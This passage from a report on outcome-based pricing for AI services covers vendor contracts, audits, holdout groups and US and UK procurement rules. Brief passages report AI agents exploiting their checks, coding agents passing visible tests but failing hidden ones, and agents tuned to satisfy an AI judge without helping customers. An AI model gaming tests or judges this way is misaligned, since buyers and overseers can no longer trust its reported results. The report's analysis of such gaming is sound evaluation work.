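|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 34% | 38% | $84 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1% | 95% | $531 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Under 0.01% | 99.9% | About $26,000 |

Ten results are weak evidence of which model produced them, so a rule that protects an honest vendor also protects a dishonest one. Only an unreasonably large payment would make the small difference in their chances matter. Longer contracts provide more evidence.

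The payment has to be even larger if the vendor doesn't know when the buyer will leave. Velasevic and colleagues call the ratio between the two payments the price of robustness. In their calculations for the two Claude models, this ratio rises as α falls and as the maximum contract length grows.

If the buyer doesn't know either model's success rate, the vendor can promise a level of service, and the buyer can keep a similar score that rises after each result below that level. A contract can also deter swaps other than the one it was designed to prevent. Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract to stop a vendor replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it also deterred a switch to any other Claude model on the same leaderboard.

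No vendor has tested these contracts by trying to game them. They depend on the buyer having enough bargaining power to set the terms and being able to tell success from failure.

### Paying for a closer look

Checking an answer can cost more than producing it, so Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest checking only some answers. They describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues, based on existing data, in which a vendor chooses among three OpenAI models and the buyer wants the best, GPT-4o. The buyer first checks the answer's length, which is free. A long answer earns the vendor $0.03 with no further checks. If the answer is short, the buyer pays to have another advanced model write a reference answer, and the vendor earns $0.47 if its answer compares well. The buyer does 14% better than with a contract based on length alone.

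The calculation treats each model's answer lengths as fixed, but a real vendor could change them. Since $0.03 is about 6% of $0.47, shortening a long answer would pay whenever the short version had more than about a 6% chance of passing inspection.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract called OutcomeShare that also penalises bad work. The AI vendor and the employee who uses its agent each get a share of the value of verified work. An employee who approves defective work risks a fine, which the firm sets at the damage divided by the chance of an audit. If a defect does $1,000 of damage and the firm audits one delivery in ten, the fine is $10,000.

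| Weekly result | Correct deliveries | Defective deliveries | Vendor's revenue | Firm's profit | Employee's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy token use, billed per token | 9.8 | 15.6 | $2 | −$5,429 | $2,400 |
| Economical use, billed per token | 38.3 | 61.3 | $3 | −$14,746 | $2,400 |
| Economical use, OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $535 | $275 | $3,443 |

Much of this is simulated. AI agents did the coding tasks and outside tests checked the code, but the "employees" were language models told to keep working or to economise, and Xu and colleagues assumed the value of the work, the salaries and the accuracy of the inspections. They applied the payment rules only after the work was finished, so the table can't show whether OutcomeShare would make anyone work better. The firm's $275 profit is also uncertain, since the range of plausible results includes losses.

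Most of the improvement over economical use with token billing comes from inspection, which holds back 58 of 61 defective deliveries and about half of the correct ones. A firm with an inspection this good could screen work without sharing revenue.

The simulation also produced something like parking. On one set of coding tasks, economical use cut tokens by more than half, while the overall success rate barely changed, from 49% to 48%. But success on the hardest tasks fell from 40% to 25%, partly because the simulated employees accepted faulty work too soon.

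### When software marks the work

A buyer with thousands of results a day can't have people check them all, so the judge will usually be software too. Thaman's detector used fixed rules instead of an AI model. Manual review confirmed 47 of 50 runs it had flagged and found no exploits in 50 unflagged runs. But 50 runs are too few to rule out that it misses an exploit in one of every 20 unflagged runs, and at that rate it would miss nearly as many exploits as it catches. *Open-Endedness Bench* used an AI judge, and auditors agreed with most but not all of its flags on the task where it flagged the most runs.

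The Taobao trial is closer to what customer service buyers need. Its monitoring software found nothing wrong in the chats that the agent finished alone, yet customers rated them 0.86 points lower than similar chats handled by people. These customers came back for help no more often than the others, so the agent may have solved their problems in a way they disliked. A judge that checks only whether the agent met the request would miss their dissatisfaction.

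The parties can set a price that allows for the judge's random errors. If an agent fails in 4,000 of 10,000 conversations and the judge wrongly passes 10% of those failures, the buyer pays for 400 extra resolutions. The larger danger is that the errors stop being random. A vendor that keeps whichever version of the agent scores best will gradually find answers that the judge passes but that don't help customers, so the judge's error rate can rise after the parties sign the contract.

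### Can a buyer simply test the software first?

Conversation logs make results easy to count, but they don't record what would have happened without the software. At Taobao, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days, and the AI agent did not significantly change that rate. If the company had paid per resolution, it would have paid for chats that its own workers would have settled about as often. It did save time, since chats became 3.2% shorter overall.

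Taobao knows this because it ran a lottery, which is easier to do with software than with the services of a charity or a clinic. It assigned workers by employee number, used records it already kept and finished in 17 days, without anyone having to turn away a homeless person or a sick patient. A buyer can also try several products on its own past cases before it signs a contract, which it could never do with several training providers and the same trainees.

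The test still needs care. Because the AI agent also improved the workers' other chats, a lottery that assigned individual chats would have missed part of its effect. A small company may wait months for enough cases, and so may a large one that wants to measure whether customers stay. SpecBench suggests that good scores may mean little if the vendor has seen the test cases. The result also applies only to the version the buyer tested, which the vendor may replace a month later.

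### Prices that go out of date

A fixed price per result also goes out of date faster when computing costs are falling. In the earlier example, a vendor that charged $0.99 and resolved 70% of conversations made 28 cents per resolution. If its cost per conversation falls from 50 cents to 10, it makes 85 cents, and a buyer with a three-year contract gets none of the saving. Buyers who can switch vendors may pay less, since competition pushes prices down.

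Price competition carries the risk that AI agents will train less. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents bid for work. When the agents could see the winning prices, they undercut one another and spent less time training, but they trained more when pay depended on the quality of their work.

Costs can also rise, for instance when agents take more steps per task. In *TokenBank*, Nexilume Research (2026) tested its own system for insuring against rising costs. The system pays the buyer if the price of using a model rises above an agreed level. In a simulation with rising prices, the contracts cut average spending by $305 but made it slightly less predictable, a poor result for insurance, which is meant to make spending more predictable.

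The counterfactual changes too. As free AI assistants improve, more customers will be able to solve their problems without contacting the company. A baseline that was accurate when the contract began would then credit the vendor for more and more problems that customers could have solved themselves.

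## When should a buyer pay for AI on results, and on what terms?

A buyer can correct an old baseline by measuring it again if the contract allows it. But, for example, no clause will let a benefits office tell this month whether its software wrongly refused a claimant who never appeals. So before negotiating terms, a buyer has to decide whether paying on results suits the work.

### Five tests

The case for paying on results is strong only if all of these are true:

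1. The result is visible before payment falls due. Reoffending figures took two years to reach England's probation companies.
2. The vendor controls most of what causes the result. Reoffending also depends on housing and drug treatment, which the probation companies didn't run.
3. Harm outside the payment metric is small, or somebody checks for it separately. Under WISeR, a company can profit from a wrongful refusal that nobody contests.
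4. The contract covers enough cases to carry the assessment cost. Proving what a course for 100 people achieved can cost more than the course.
5. The buyer can find out what would have happened without the service. Nobody could for Utah's preschool bond, which had no control group.

The table applies the tests to four uses of AI.

| | Customer support | Benefit claims | Tutoring | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
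| Is the result visible in time? | Mostly, within a week or so | Wrong refusals often stay hidden | After a term or a year | Test results at once, some faults months later |
| Does the vendor control it? | Partly, since the buyer sets refund rules and writes help pages | Mostly, if the evidence is complete | Partly, since attendance and teachers matter | Mostly |
| Is other harm small? | For most questions | No | Usually | If engineers review the code |
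| Are there enough cases? | At large companies | At national agencies | Only across many schools | At large companies |
| Is there a counterfactual? | A lottery among customers | Human decisions on a random sample | A lottery among pupils or classes | Close to zero for old, neglected bugs |

Code repair is the best fit for payment on results. A bug that has sat in a company's queue for two years would probably have stayed there without the vendor, so nearly every fix is a real gain. The buyer can run tests that the vendor has never seen, which matters because coding agents in SpecBench did far worse on hidden tests than on visible ones. It can then hold back part of the fee for a couple of months in case the fix breaks something else. The buyer should also choose the bugs, since a vendor that earns the same fee for each one will pick the easy ones.

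Customer support is suitable for payment on results if the volume is large and the buyer doesn't treat a customer's silence as success. Vendors wait two to 72 hours for a reply, which is too short for many problems. A customer told that a refund is on its way won't know for several days whether that's true.

Tutoring is a weaker case for paying on results because measuring its effect reliably takes many pupils. A lottery with 100 pupils in each group has a margin of error of about 0.28 standard deviations on a test score, before any adjustment for earlier scores. That is larger than the gain from many good programmes. With 1,000 in each group, the margin is about 0.09. A single school therefore can't reliably tell whether it got what it paid for, but a group of districts could tie part of the fee to results.

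Paying on results is a poor fit for benefit claims because it could harm claimants. A fee for each refusal or each approval would reward the vendor for refusing or approving too many claims. Paying only for decisions that an independent reviewer upholds would treat both errors alike, but if the fee were $5, the vendor would lose only that amount for wrongly refusing someone a benefit worth $6,000 a year. The agency would do better to pay a fixed fee, audit the approvals and have its own staff make every refusal.

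If the AI could cause serious harm that nobody checks for, that is a reason not to pay on results at all. Some other problems can be handled by changing the terms. If the vendor controls only part of the result, the buyer can make a smaller share of the fee depend on it. If the buyer can roughly estimate how many of the results would have happened anyway (the deadweight), it can lower the price to allow for them.

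### What a $1.50 resolution costs a city

Suppose a city puts an AI system on its website to answer questions about rubbish collection, parking permits and local taxes. In a year the system handles 100,000 enquiries. The vendor bills for 60,000 resolutions at $1.50 each, or $90,000.

The city pays an auditor $10,000 to check a random sample of 400 billed conversations. The auditor reads the transcripts, contacts the residents and estimates that the system actually resolved 80% of the cases, plus or minus 4 percentage points. That is about 48,000 of the 60,000.

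The city also keeps a holdout group, a small random share of enquirers who see its old help pages instead of the AI. In this group, 24% settle their question without staff, compared with 48% of people who use the AI. So about half of the 48,000 would have found an answer anyway, and the AI added 24,000 resolutions.

| What the city counts | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Resolutions on the bill | 60,000 | $1.50 |
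| Resolutions that the audit supports | 48,000 | $2.08 |
| Resolutions that the AI added | 24,000 | $4.17 |

The lower two rows include the $10,000 audit but not the cost of checking the holdout group. The city has to judge that group by the same standard, because people also leave help pages in frustration. Checking 400 people in the holdout group at the same rate would add another $10,000 and raise the cost per added resolution to $4.58. With sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about $3.80 to $5.70.

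Suppose each added resolution saves five minutes of an employee's time, worth $3. The city has then spent $100,000 to save $72,000 of staff time, though a manager who compares $3 with $1.50 will conclude that the AI has halved the cost of an answer. The city saves even the $72,000 only if it cuts employees' hours or gives them other work, a problem that share-in-savings contracts also had. It may still want a service that answers at midnight, but it should know that it is paying extra for it.

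Suppose another vendor offers equally good software for a flat $60,000 a year. The table compares the vendors' bills with the bill under a third contract, which pays $3.75 for each added resolution. It leaves out the cost of checking.

| What happens | Billed | Truly resolved | Added | Flat fee | $1.50 per billed resolution | $3.75 per added resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goes as expected | 60,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
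| The vendor counts more loosely | 80,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 |
| The AI gets much worse | 30,000 | 24,000 | 0 | $60,000 | $45,000 | $0 |
| The city improves its help pages | 60,000 | 48,000 | 12,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 |

If all goes as expected, the flat fee plus the audit costs $2.92 per added resolution. Paying per billed resolution is cheaper only if the vendor bills for fewer than 40,000 resolutions. Under per-resolution billing, the city still pays $45,000 when the AI adds no resolutions, because the vendor bills for people who would have found the answer themselves.

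Only the contract in the last column protects the city fully, but its payment is also the most sensitive to chance. If the city checks only 400 people in each group, sampling error could move a $90,000 bill by about $18,000 either way. A vendor would want a higher price to accept that risk.

### Setting the price

A vendor paid only $1.50 per resolution gains $1.50 from every false one. If the city pays $45,000 a year plus 75 cents per resolution, the expected total is the same, but the vendor earns half as much from a false resolution. The fixed payment also helps the vendor cover its computing costs in a bad month. However, the vendor has half as much reason to improve the software. Nobody has established the right share of payment to tie to results. Tiny adjustments made no difference at American nursing facilities, while tying a quarter of providers' income to results in Britain improved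 some care but required a lot of record-keeping.

Higher prices for harder questions give the vendor a reason to work on them. The city might pay $1 for a question about collection days and $4 for one about a disputed parking fine. But if the vendor's software sorts the questions, easy ones may be billed as hard. The city should sort enquiries by subject before the AI answers, and use past cases to check that its categories predict how often the AI succeeds. The British government's payment groups for jobseekers were poor predictors of who would find work.

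A fee for correctly handing a resident to a human discourages the vendor from keeping people in a chat that isn't helping. Suppose the vendor earns $1.50 per resolution, and another try by the AI has a 20% chance of solving the problem and a 30% chance that the resident gives up and leaves. If silence counts as success, another try earns the vendor 75 cents on average, so a 50-cent handover fee won't change its behaviour. If the city pays only for the number of resolutions that the audit supports, another try earns 30 cents on average, and the vendor does better by handing over.

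Too high a fee would encourage the vendor to hand over questions it could have answered. At 50 cents the risk is small, because a question with a 90% chance of success is worth an average of $1.35 to the vendor if it tries to answer. Someone must still judge which handovers were correct, so the audit needs to include some of them.

Contracts that last more than a year also need a price review, because computing costs may fall substantially. But a vendor that expects to lose all its savings at the next review has little reason to cut costs. The parties can agree in advance on a formula for sharing savings. For example, the vendor could keep the first year's savings and split later ones with the city.

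The definition of a resolution should stay fixed between reviews. If a vendor starts charging for more of the cases it hands over, as HubSpot did, the buyer pays more for each solved problem even if the listed price stays the same.

### Checking the count

Zendesk and Atlassian use their own models to determine whether a conversation counts as a resolution. An auditor whom the vendor doesn't pay removes that conflict of interest. The auditor would cut the city's bill from $90,000 to $72,000, give or take about $3,500, and the saving would more than cover the $10,000 fee. A vendor that expects the audit may ask for $1.88 per resolution instead of $1.50. The city would then save nothing on the bill, but the vendor would no longer gain by overcounting.

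The auditor may be biased the other way, toward finding failures, because each one saves its client money. The contract can guard against this by letting the vendor see the sampled cases and send some of them to a second reviewer. A low response rate is harder to deal with. If only 150 of the 400 residents answer the auditor's questions, the margin of error is much wider than 4 points, and if satisfied residents are less likely to answer, the estimate is also biased.

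The precision of an audit depends on the size of the sample and very little on the size of the contract. A town with 5,000 billed resolutions would pay the vendor $7,500 and the auditor $10,000. It could share an audit with other towns that use the same product, or pay the vendor a flat fee instead.

A holdout group lets the city estimate what would have happened without the AI, but some residents have to manage without it. That is acceptable when a resident is asking about collection days, but not when they are about to lose their home. The comparison also gets less fair if nobody updates the old help pages, because the AI will look better as the pages get worse. Since chance has a large effect on the number of added resolutions, the city would do better to use the holdout group for the yearly price review than for calculating each bill.

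A clawback clause lets the buyer recover a payment when a result doesn't last. The city could take back the $1.50 if a resident returns with the same problem within 30 days. But people who give up don't return, so a vendor could reduce its refunds by making the service harder to reach. Public buyers can also be reluctant to collect, as the Ministry of Justice was with England's probation companies. The city can avoid chasing the vendor by holding back 10% of each bill until the 30 days are over.

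### Leaving

Exit rights limit how long a buyer pays for a bad service. The city might reserve the right to end the contract if an audit supports fewer than 75% of billed resolutions. An honest vendor with a true rate of 80% would have less than a 1% chance of falling below that threshold in an audit of 400 cases.

The right is more useful if the city can take its conversation records, help articles and settings with it in a form that another product can use. It is of very little use if the city has dismissed everyone who used to answer the questions. Keeping a few of those employees on ordinary enquiries costs money, but they can help residents while the city looks for another vendor, and they will still know what a good answer looks like.

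### Public buying rules in the United States

US federal rules favour performance-based contracts, but this mostly means describing the result the agency wants instead of the work to be done. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, applies to most AI contracts put out to tender on or after 30 September 2025, but not to national security systems. Agencies are "strongly encouraged" to set objectives, plan how they will monitor quality and consider contract incentives. Before an agency ties money to a metric, it has to consider whether the metric reflects its mission and whether it can measure a baseline.

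OMB is stricter about testing. When agencies run independent evaluations, they must use their own data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see. Contracts must let agencies monitor the system regularly, for instance every quarter. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to restore an earlier version of the software if a new one falls short. It wants periodic reviews of whether the system is worth its cost, and criteria for when to stop using it. The memo requires terms that protect agencies from depending on one vendor, such as portable data and transparent pricing.

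Extra rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is the main basis for decisions on people's access to important government services. Software that decides benefit claims would normally qualify. Contracts for high-impact AI must ensure that the agency can follow minimum practices for managing risk.

Later federal rules have added to this memo without replacing it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers the reliability and neutrality of language models. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to revise their buying policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Hickok (2026) criticises the newer guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. That is a serious weakness if payment depends on the evaluation.

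The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), a 30 April executive order on federal buying in general, makes fixed-price contracts "with performance-based considerations" the default and accepts contracts that tie profit to performance. Officials must justify other types in writing, and at most agencies the head must approve any such contract worth more than $10m. The FAR Council's *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (2026) tells officials to use a firm fixed price when the risk is small or predictable, and to look for a contract that ties profit to performance when there is no reasonable basis for a firm price. An agency that has already tested a chatbot would therefore probably pay a flat fee for it.

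The order is mainly about controlling costs. A fixed price stops a contractor from billing for overruns, but the contractor can still be paid for software that helps nobody unless the contract also sets a performance standard.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges many purchases for other agencies, has gone further on monitoring with a new clause for language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run its own automated assessments and stop using a model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model perform worse. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for shutdown costs can't exceed 25% of the order.

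According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers chatbots and AI agents that handle government data, and it overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's agreements. The clause gives agencies some protection against a vendor that switches to a cheaper model, although they rely on the vendor to warn them of the switch. All these rights are just as useful under a flat fee.

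The US government still buys a lot of AI by paying for access rather than results. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a deal that gives agencies discounts on software licences and pilots until September 2028.

### Public buying rules in Britain

British guidance uses the word "outcome" freely. The Cabinet Office published a Contract Management Playbook on 26 March 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*, 2026). It recommends an outcome-based approach with regular checks that a contract meets users' expectations (DWF, *New Contract Management Playbook published by the Cabinet Office*). The Institute for Government (2025), a think tank, wants public bodies to judge suppliers by outcomes instead of inputs and outputs.

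Neither of these recommendations requires payment to depend on outcomes. The word "outcome" can also mean something quite modest. Find a Tender (2026) describes a national framework for buying digital services that has a section called "Digital Outcomes", which covers software development and design. An outcome there is closer to delivering a working application than to solving a resident's problem.

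Other British guidance is closer to the five tests. The main policies in the UK government's *Sourcing Playbook* include running pilots, allocating risk carefully and assessing whether to make or buy a service. The government's AI Playbook calls for meaningful human control at the right stage and for involving commercial staff from the start, according to Burges Salmon's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government published*.

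### Paying for use, with a quality standard

The flat fee of $60,000 works out at 60 cents an enquiry. A vendor that earns 60 cents whether it answers a question or passes it on has no reason to hold on to hard cases or to count frustrated residents as satisfied. But it can make more money by spending less on each answer, as the AI models did in the simulated market where mistakes cost nothing.

So the contract needs a quality standard, with a penalty large enough to deter the vendor from missing it. If a cheaper model would save the vendor $20,000 a year and the audit has an even chance of catching the decline, the penalty has to be more than $40,000. Even then, the vendor has no financial reason to do better than the standard. The buyer also has to enforce the standard, which the British government failed to do in its Work Programme.

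Supporters of results-based pricing reply, reasonably, that it helps a buyer who can't judge the product in advance, because it reveals what the vendor knows. A vendor with weak software won't want a contract that pays only for audited results, whereas one with strong software can offer it cheaply. This doesn't work if silence counts as success, because a vendor with weak software can then profit too.

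### Trying it in stages

Most buyers of AI can judge the product at least roughly in advance. The city could start by having each vendor's system answer 300 past enquiries that the vendor has never seen. Next, its staff could use the best system to draft replies, which they would check before sending. Then it could give the AI to a random 5% of residents, and expand only if those residents got more of their problems solved. In Britain, even a pilot has to follow the Procurement Act 2023, so the city would also need to plan how to move from the trial to a full contract.

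A trial with an easy exit can protect a buyer better than paying on results. A city that pays a flat $5,000 a month and has the right to leave loses $15,000 if it notices after three months that its AI adds nothing. Under the contract at $1.50 per resolution, it would lose $45,000 over a full year. The trial and exit only protect the city if it keeps measuring, because vendors change their models after the trial ends.

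Results-based payment makes more sense when a buyer can't leave quickly. If a company has to spend a year connecting an AI system to its accounts before using it, it won't learn much from a short trial. It may then be worth paying extra for a contract that makes much of the vendor's income depend on results.

### Running the service in-house

A buyer can also employ its own engineers to run a model. They aren't paid per resolution, so they have no fee to gain by overcounting, although their manager may still prefer figures that make the service look good. Two engineers at $150,000 each would cost the city three times what it now spends on the vendor and the audit, so this option suits a national agency or a group of cities that share a team.

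Many organisations will end up somewhere in between. The UK government's *The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook* recommends a mixed model in which suppliers add to the government's own teams, after a thorough assessment of the options. For benefit claims, the agency might license a model for a flat fee and have its own staff handle the rules, testing and refusals. It has enough cases to justify employing engineers, and it must defend each refusal on appeal whoever wrote the software.
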